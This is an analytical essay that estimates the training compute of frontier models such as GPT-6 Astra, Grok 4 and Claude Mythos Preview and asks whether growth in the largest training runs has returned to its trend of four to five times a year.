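The comparison favours Astra more strongly under the same assumptions for both runs. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. Astra's reported 90 to 120 days on 100,000 GPUs comes to a similar 216 to 288 million GPU-hours, but each GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. With the same number format and utilisation as Grok 4, Astra would have used 2.2 to 3.0 times as much compute, or 1.1 to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would have matched Grok 4's compute after 41 days.

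The totals in the table are lower because the estimate for Grok 4 implies unusually efficient training. If that estimate is too high, a smaller run could exceed Grok 4's. If xAI did train that efficiently, OpenAI may have done so too.

There is about a 75% chance that Astra was larger than Grok 4, even without assuming that the two companies were equally efficient. This rough estimate assumes that the Grok 4 figure is right to within a factor of three, that Astra trained for 60 to 180 days, and that it achieved 20% to 80% of the 16-bit peak speed, with all values in each range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. (80% of the 16-bit peak is the same speed as 40% of the 8-bit peak.)

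Under its rules, Epoch AI would probably rate an Astra estimate "Likely", with a tenfold margin either way, because OpenAI disclosed neither the training time nor the utilisation. Applying that margin to the middle of the range, about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, lowers the chance to 65%. Both figures leave out any GPUs beyond the first 100,000, and possibly all of Astra's RL, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

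### How much of it was reinforcement learning?

Clark's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs was for pre-training, and it is unclear what hardware OpenAI used for RL. OpenAI could have moved the same chips to RL when pre-training ended, or generated rollouts at other sites. If pre-training took 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, RL at 10% of that would bring the total to 7.5 × 10²⁶, and RL at 100% would bring it to 1.4 × 10²⁷.

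Token prices are weak evidence of how to convert chip time into operations. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, the same five-to-one ratio of output to input prices that xAI charged for Grok 4. By the reasoning used for Grok 4, RL that took as much chip time as pre-training would perform about half as many operations, which would bring Astra's total to about 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

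The reported 90 to 120 days might also cover both pre-training and RL. If 120 days were split equally between them, pre-training would use 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation and RL about 2.3 × 10²⁶, for a total of 6.8 × 10²⁶. The total would still be above Grok 4's, but pre-training alone would be a third smaller than in the 90-day case.

Two other remarks make it unclear how much compute to count. Brockman told Stratechery that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment. That could mean further training, or it could mean testing, which doesn't belong in the total. OpenAI also said, according to Axios, that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. The compute used to run those models belongs in the total if they scored rollouts, but not if they only monitored for faults.

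### The newest Grok models

xAI pre-trained at least two large models in 2026, and one of them could be larger than Astra. By early June it had finished Grok V9-Medium, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. According to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), that is about three times the size of the model xAI was then offering to customers. Elon Musk's post, reproduced on the website Backlist, describes the model as having "finished training" although RL was still to begin.

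V9-Medium's parameter count doesn't show that it was a record run, because the number of training tokens and the share of active parameters are unknown. If it trained on 40 trillion tokens, as Meta's Scout did, pre-training would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with every parameter active for each token, about the same as Grok 3, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a tenth active. To reach Grok 4's total, it would have needed 56 trillion tokens with all parameters active, or 560 trillion with a tenth active. V9-Medium was therefore probably a smaller run than Grok 4, unless xAI used an unusually large amount of text.

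Grok 4.8 is harder to rule out. In November, Musk wrote that "Training (aka pre-training) is done" and that the model was in RL, as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. He planned a limited rollout that week and expected Grok 5 to surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). These statements are about performance and timing, so they can't be used to estimate compute.

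xAI's parent company, SpaceX, certainly has the hardware. Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* reports that Musk described two buildings at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, each with 220,000 GB300 GPUs set up for training. GB300s have about the same 16-bit speed as GB200s, so one building running for 90 days at 35% utilisation would perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than twice Astra's total under the same assumptions. But Musk didn't connect either building to a particular model. A third training building of the same size was due to open in late November, too late for Grok 4.8's pre-training.

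### Claude and Gemini

The only figure available for comparing Anthropic's runs is the speculative forum estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos Preview. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic released two newer models on 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 for general users and Claude Mythos 5.2 for verified users. Neither can be ranked without a chip count or a training time.

Astra's capability lead over Anthropic's models is too small to suggest a large difference in training compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Even a large gap in scores would have been poor evidence about training compute.

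Google's 2026 Gemini models can't be ranked either, because the same inputs are missing. Anthropic and Google both had enough chips for a run the size of Astra's. Astra's cluster was equivalent to about 253,000 H100s, which is 21% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and 16% of what it estimates Google DeepMind had. The omission of Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Gemini from the ranking is therefore not evidence that their runs were smaller.

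OpenAI's next run could be much larger than any of these. Huang expects it to use 400,000 GPUs, which would perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation. But the run has no start date, as Infobae points out.

### The leader under each rule

The ranking below uses 90 days at 35% utilisation for Astra's pre-training and adds between 10% and 100% for RL.

| Models included | Pre-training only | All stages summed |
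|---|---|---|
| General releases only | GPT-6 Astra, at 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ahead of Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ | GPT-6 Astra, at 7.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ahead of Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Limited releases too | Claude Mythos Preview, at about 10²⁷ FLOP, nominally ahead of GPT-6 Astra | Too close to call between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra |

Astra's lead is most secure when we count only pre-training and only generally released models, because this excludes Grok 4's RL, and Grok 4 probably used Grok 3's base model. The same method as before gives a roughly 73% to 87% chance that Astra's pre-training was larger than Grok 3's.

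Mythos Preview has the highest compute estimate, but its lead over Astra is so small compared with the estimate's 31-fold margin of error that Mythos is only slightly more likely than not to be the larger run. The estimate also doesn't separate pre-training from RL. If the 10²⁷ FLOP covers both, Mythos might not lead in pre-training, and if it covers only pre-training, Mythos could also lead in total compute.

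On 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra may have replaced GPT-6 Astra as the generally released model with the largest training run. If OpenAI built both on the same base model, they have the same pre-training compute, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a slightly larger total.

If the list includes only models with published estimates, the largest generally released model is instead Grok 4 when all training stages count. Grok 4 ties with Grok 3 on pre-training alone. Adding limited releases would put Mythos Preview first, though its estimate is the weakest of the three.

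## Does the trend look restored or broken under each way of counting?

GPT-6 Astra probably set the first new record for training compute in fourteen months, but it was probably too small to bring the record back to the trend of growing four to five times a year. The record followed that trend from GPT-4 to Grok 3. It was slightly below the trend when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and it has fallen further behind since.

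The annual growth between two records is

growth per year = (C₂ ÷ C₁)^(1/years)

where C₁ and C₂ are the compute of the earlier and later runs. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, came out on 14 March 2023, and Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10²⁶, came out 2.32 years later:

(5.0 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.1 × 10²⁵)^(1/2.32) ≈ 3.9

The table applies the same formula to each counting rule, always starting from GPT-4.

| What is counted | Latest record and date | Compute (FLOP) | Growth per year |
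|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.3x |
| All stages | Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.9x |
| Pre-training only | Grok 3's base model, still the record in July 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.4x |
| All stages, without xAI | GPT-4.5, still the record in July 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.7x |
| OpenAI's flagships only | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6x |
| General releases with a published estimate | Grok 4, still the record in December 2026 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.3x |
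| Pre-training only | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.7x |
| All stages | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 7.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.8x to 3.3x |
| Pre-training only, highest estimate | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.2x |
| Teacher's compute added to its student | Hypothetical student of Astra, September 2026 | 1.1 to 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.1x to 3.7x |
| Limited releases too | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.5x |
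| Hidden runs too | Hypothetical run at OpenAI's ceiling, September 2026 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.9x |

The GPT-5 figure comes from Epoch AI, which labels it Speculative. The hypothetical student is a tenth of Astra's size and trains on the same amount of text, so its inclusive total is 43% higher than Astra's.

### How far behind is the record?

If training compute had grown 4x a year since GPT-4, the largest run of September 2026 would have used 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 5x a year, it would have used 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra's likely total of 7.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 5 to 11 months behind the 4x trend and 10 to 15 months behind the 5x trend. To reach 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in pre-training alone, 100,000 of Astra's GPUs would have had to run for almost a year at 35% of their 16-bit peak.

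Past GPT generations give a similar comparison. Josh You told Transformer in 2025 that a hundredfold increase in compute every two years was unrealistic because it required tenfold growth each year. He thought a hundredfold increase every three years, or 4.6x a year, might be feasible. Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4 with roughly 36 to 67 times its compute.

Astra could still be on the 4x line. The chance that its total reached 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP is about 12% if its training time and utilisation are as uncertain as in the comparison with Grok 4, and reinforcement learning (RL) added between 10% and 100%. The chance is about 25% if the total is instead centred on 10²⁷ FLOP with the tenfold margin of a "Likely" estimate.

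### Which choices move the result?

Counting RL or a teacher's compute raises the annual growth rate by much less than it raises the total, because the formula spreads the increase over the whole period. Over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, doubling the final run's compute raises the annual rate by 22%. The final run would have to be 3.5 times as large to raise the rate from 2.8x to 4x. Counting RL roughly doubles Astra's total at most, and counting the teacher's compute adds less than 50%. With both counted in full, the rate is 3.7x, still below 4x.

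The end date matters more. Grok 4 implies a growth rate of 3.9x when measured to July 2025, but 2.3x when measured to December 2026. Counting only published estimates therefore shows a large slowdown, part of which may be due to a lack of disclosure.

Counting unreleased models could restore the trend, since a hidden run could be several times larger than any known one. A hidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP would give growth of 3.0x a year by September 2026, and one of 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the estimated ceiling for OpenAI, would give 4.9x. But nobody has published evidence of a run that size.

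The error in a single estimate can matter more than all of these choices. With a tenfold margin either way around the estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra, growth up to that model could be anywhere from 1.6x to 5.9x a year. The lower limit for the record series is 2.5x, because Grok 4 would still be the record in September 2026 if Astra were smaller. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview has a 31-fold margin, which gives a range from just over 1x to almost 11x a year.

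When Epoch AI raised its estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the implied growth at OpenAI since GPT-4 rose from 1.8x to 3.2x a year. The revision turned a severe slowdown at OpenAI into a mild one, without any change in what was counted.

The GPT-4 estimate matters just as much, because every row starts from it. Epoch AI labels it Speculative, but it is probably more reliable than that label suggests. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, calculates it in three ways. Reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens give 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reports of 25,000 A100 chips running for three months at 33% utilisation give 2.0 × 10²⁵. A rule of thumb that each GPT generation uses a hundred times as much compute as the last gives 3 × 10²⁵.

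The first two methods depend on leaks and the third is crude, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, using tmychow's preferred figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ would lower the growth rate to Astra by only about 5%.

### The starting date and one unusual company

The same run can look like a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on the starting date. The next table shows growth to Astra's likely total from several starting points.

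| Starting point | Compute (FLOP) | Growth per year to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3.5x to 3.8x |
| PaLM, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.6x to 4.2x |
| The record on 13 March 2023 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.0x to 6.0x |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8x to 3.3x |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.7x to 3.4x |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4x to 2.4x |

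Measuring from the day before GPT-4's release instead of the release date nearly doubles the growth rate. The release date is the fairer starting point, because the period that starts a day earlier begins with an old record just before one large jump and ends just after another. GPT-4 was about where the usual trend would have put it, since the record grew about 4.6x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Astra falls slightly short of a trend of 4x a year even when the count starts from GPT-3. Growth at that rate since May 2020 would have produced a run of 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Growth since Grok 4 has been slower still. If OpenAI trained Astra as efficiently as xAI is thought to have trained Grok 4, Astra's pre-training used 2.2 to 3.0 times as much compute as the whole Grok 4 run, which is growth of 2.0x to 2.6x a year.

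The growth rate in 2025 depends mostly on one company, xAI. Without its models, the largest training run as of July 2025 was GPT-4.5's, and growth since GPT-4 was 2.7x a year instead of 3.9x. If the older estimate for GPT-4.5 had been right, the largest run without xAI would have been Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and growth would have been 2.3x a year. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

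xAI is arguably unusual. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that the company had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". But xAI did use the compute, so a trend that excludes it shows only how the other developers behaved. By September 2026 excluding xAI no longer affects the main result, because Astra probably leads either way.

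OpenAI's flagship models show a much sharper dip and recovery. Growth was only 1.6x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then between 10x and 17x a year over the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra. A reader who followed only OpenAI could reasonably say the company had returned to scaling up, although its growth since GPT-4 has still averaged only about 3x a year.

### Why Epoch AI still gives 5x

Epoch AI still gives growth of 5x a year for frontier language models. This can be right while the record lags, partly because the figure describes the models with the most compute, which aren't always the best ones. In September 2025, Epoch AI pointed to Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating rival laboratories' best models. For two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of less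 than 1.6x a year.

A line fitted to data since 2020 also reacts slowly to recent changes. Suppose frontier compute grew 5x a year from January 2020 to the end of 2024 and then stopped growing. With models spread evenly over time, a line fitted a year later would still have a slope of 4.4x a year. After two years without growth, the slope would be 3.6x. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its estimate is 4x to 6x, so growth could stop for a year without moving the estimate outside that interval.

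The fit also seems to include few or no models from the past year, and the training compute of top-five models can keep growing while followers catch up with the leader. The 5x figure is therefore a good average for the years since 2020 but weak evidence of the growth rate in late 2026.

### A pause while developers scaled up reinforcement learning

In September 2025, Epoch AI attributed the pause in larger runs to RL still being cheap to scale up. It expected this to change within about a year, when tripling RL would mean nearly tripling the whole budget, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Developers were still building data centres, so they would have plenty of chips when they returned to larger runs.

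In a post, tmychow reached a similar conclusion from the cost of serving customers. RL for many fields is expensive, and training in one can make a model worse in others. Reasoning models also write a long chain of thought for every question, which the developer must pay to generate. At some point it becomes cheaper to pre-train a larger model that needs fewer tokens to reach an answer.

That argument depends on larger pre-training runs still improving models. To test this, tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were released within eight months of each other. tmychow fitted their benchmark scores to their pre-training compute, then extrapolated to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the fit predicted, or better. This is reasonable evidence that larger pre-training still improved scores,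 though GPT-4.5 may have had better data and methods than the Llama models, which would make the effect of compute look larger than it was.

Astra was probably a larger run than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI predicted. But Epoch AI also thought training compute would probably return to its original trend, and Astra's likely total is too low for that. Epoch AI had acknowledged that this could happen if shortages of good pre-training data or RL tasks proved harder to overcome than it expected.

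### A lasting move away from larger pre-training

The opposite view is that bigger pre-training runs stopped being worth the money. Transformer traced this view to headlines in autumn 2024 reporting that companies were getting too little benefit from additional pre-training. GPT-4.5 then disappointed many people. You said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. OpenAI's former chief research officer, Bob McGrew, disagreed that pre-training was dead and thought it was only on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

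According to Epoch AI's reply, Toby Ord thinks RL is also approaching its limits, so most further progress will have to come from letting models think for longer when they answer. His claim is about the benefits of training compute, not how much companies will use, but a company that agreed with him would have good reason to spend more on answering questions and less on larger runs.

The best evidence for a lasting change is that the record for pre-training compute grew only about 1.5x a year from Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to Astra, at 6.8 × 10²⁶. That evidence isn't strong, because the highest estimate for Astra would raise the growth rate to 4.1x a year. Developers also haven't given up on large pre-training runs. xAI pre-trained new models in 2026, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects OpenAI's next run to use 400,000 GPUs. Growth in pre-training has plausibly slowed, but it doesn't seem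 to have ended.

### Limits from chips and time

The third explanation is that training runs can't keep growing much faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. It also found signs of further slowing, but they weren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A separate estimate from November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is that total computing capacity grew 2.6x over a year.

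If utilisation and number format stay the same, the growth of the largest run is

growth in chip supply × growth in run length × growth in the run's share of all chips

Since 2020, the length of training runs for the five largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x, according to Epoch AI. Combined with 2.5x annual growth in chip supply, that would let the compute used in the largest runs grow 3.5x a year. For it to grow 5x a year, the share of the world's chips used by record runs would also need to grow about 1.4x a year.

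Runs can't get longer indefinitely, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and the performance that a dollar buys in chips improves 1.35x, so waiting a year makes each day of training about 4.05 times as productive. For a run that must finish by a fixed date, what it achieves is then proportional to

length × 4.05^(−length)

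with length in years. This is largest at 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the two rates of progress widens the answer to between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

But OpenAI's largest runs seem to have stayed far below this limit. Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days, and Astra reportedly trained for 90 to 120. Between the two, the training cluster's peak 16-bit speed grew 2.7x a year, from about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is close to the growth in chip supply. If run length had also grown 1.4x a year from GPT-4's 95 days or so, Astra would have trained for about 300 days. At 35% utilisation, its pre-training would have used 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the 4x line.

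Most of Astra's shortfall could therefore come from training runs not getting longer. A plausible reason is that competition forces companies to release new models often. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used this reasoning for its low projection of run length, which stays at about 100 days.

Space at a single site may have limited OpenAI too. Transformer reported in 2025 that xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only data centre large enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and that other companies would have to link several sites, which is less efficient. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had the capacity of about 250,000 H100s from late December 2025 to late March 2026. Astra's cluster was about the same size, so its run probably took up the whole site.

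The record for single-site capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. If companies keep each run at one site and don't train for longer, their largest runs should grow at about that rate. Longer runs could raise that growth to 4.6x a year.

The world's supply of chips is a much looser limit. Between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating at the end of 2025, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Astra's cluster was about 2% of that, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30%. If a record run's share doubled every year, which is enough for 5x growth without longer training, it would take more than three years to reach the share those three companies had together. A company would have to give up a lot of experiments and customers long before that.

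The evidence best fits a combination of the first and third explanations. OpenAI's dip was temporary, but its recovery has so far followed the growth of its cluster. If OpenAI pre-trained its next flagship on 400,000 GPUs, for as long and as efficiently as Astra, and released it in July 2027, growth in pre-training compute since Astra would look fully restored, at 5.4x a year. Growth since GPT-4 would still be only 3.1x a year.

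### How many models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP?

Another way to test the trend is to count very large models. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. This central projection assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6x a year. A conservative scenario, in which spending on clusters levelled off, gave about 10 models by 2027, and an aggressive one gave about 80.

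The documented number is far below all three. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had figures above 10²⁶ FLOP for only two models, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. At most four models in its November 2026 table exceed that threshold, because the fifth-largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, is listed at 5.0 × 10²⁵. The projection counts a base model and its later versions once, so if Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base, the number falls to three at most.

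The true number must be higher. Astra almost certainly belongs on the list, and Claude Mythos Preview and Grok 4.8 probably do. Large developers have enough chips for such runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 37,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI's chip estimates cover five US developers, which together had more than 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI expected models without compute figures to make little difference, and this was the first assumption to fail. Its database had estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, but the number with estimates had been growing faster than the total. Extending both trends to 2030 gave 140 models a year with estimates and 155 in all, a small gap compared with the differences between the scenarios. Most of the largest models of 2026, however, have no estimate. Even so, the three to six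 identifiable runs are far short of 30, and if half of the qualifying runs were unidentified, the total would still be nearer to the conservative scenario than the central one.

A second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, uses the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and projects 103 to 306 models above it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had identified 33 by mid-2025, so reaching even the low end would require about 20 more models each year.

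Counting the companies or models above 10²⁶ FLOP can't show whether the largest training run is back on trend. That threshold is only a fifth of Grok 4's estimated total, so dozens of companies and models could pass it without the largest run getting any bigger.
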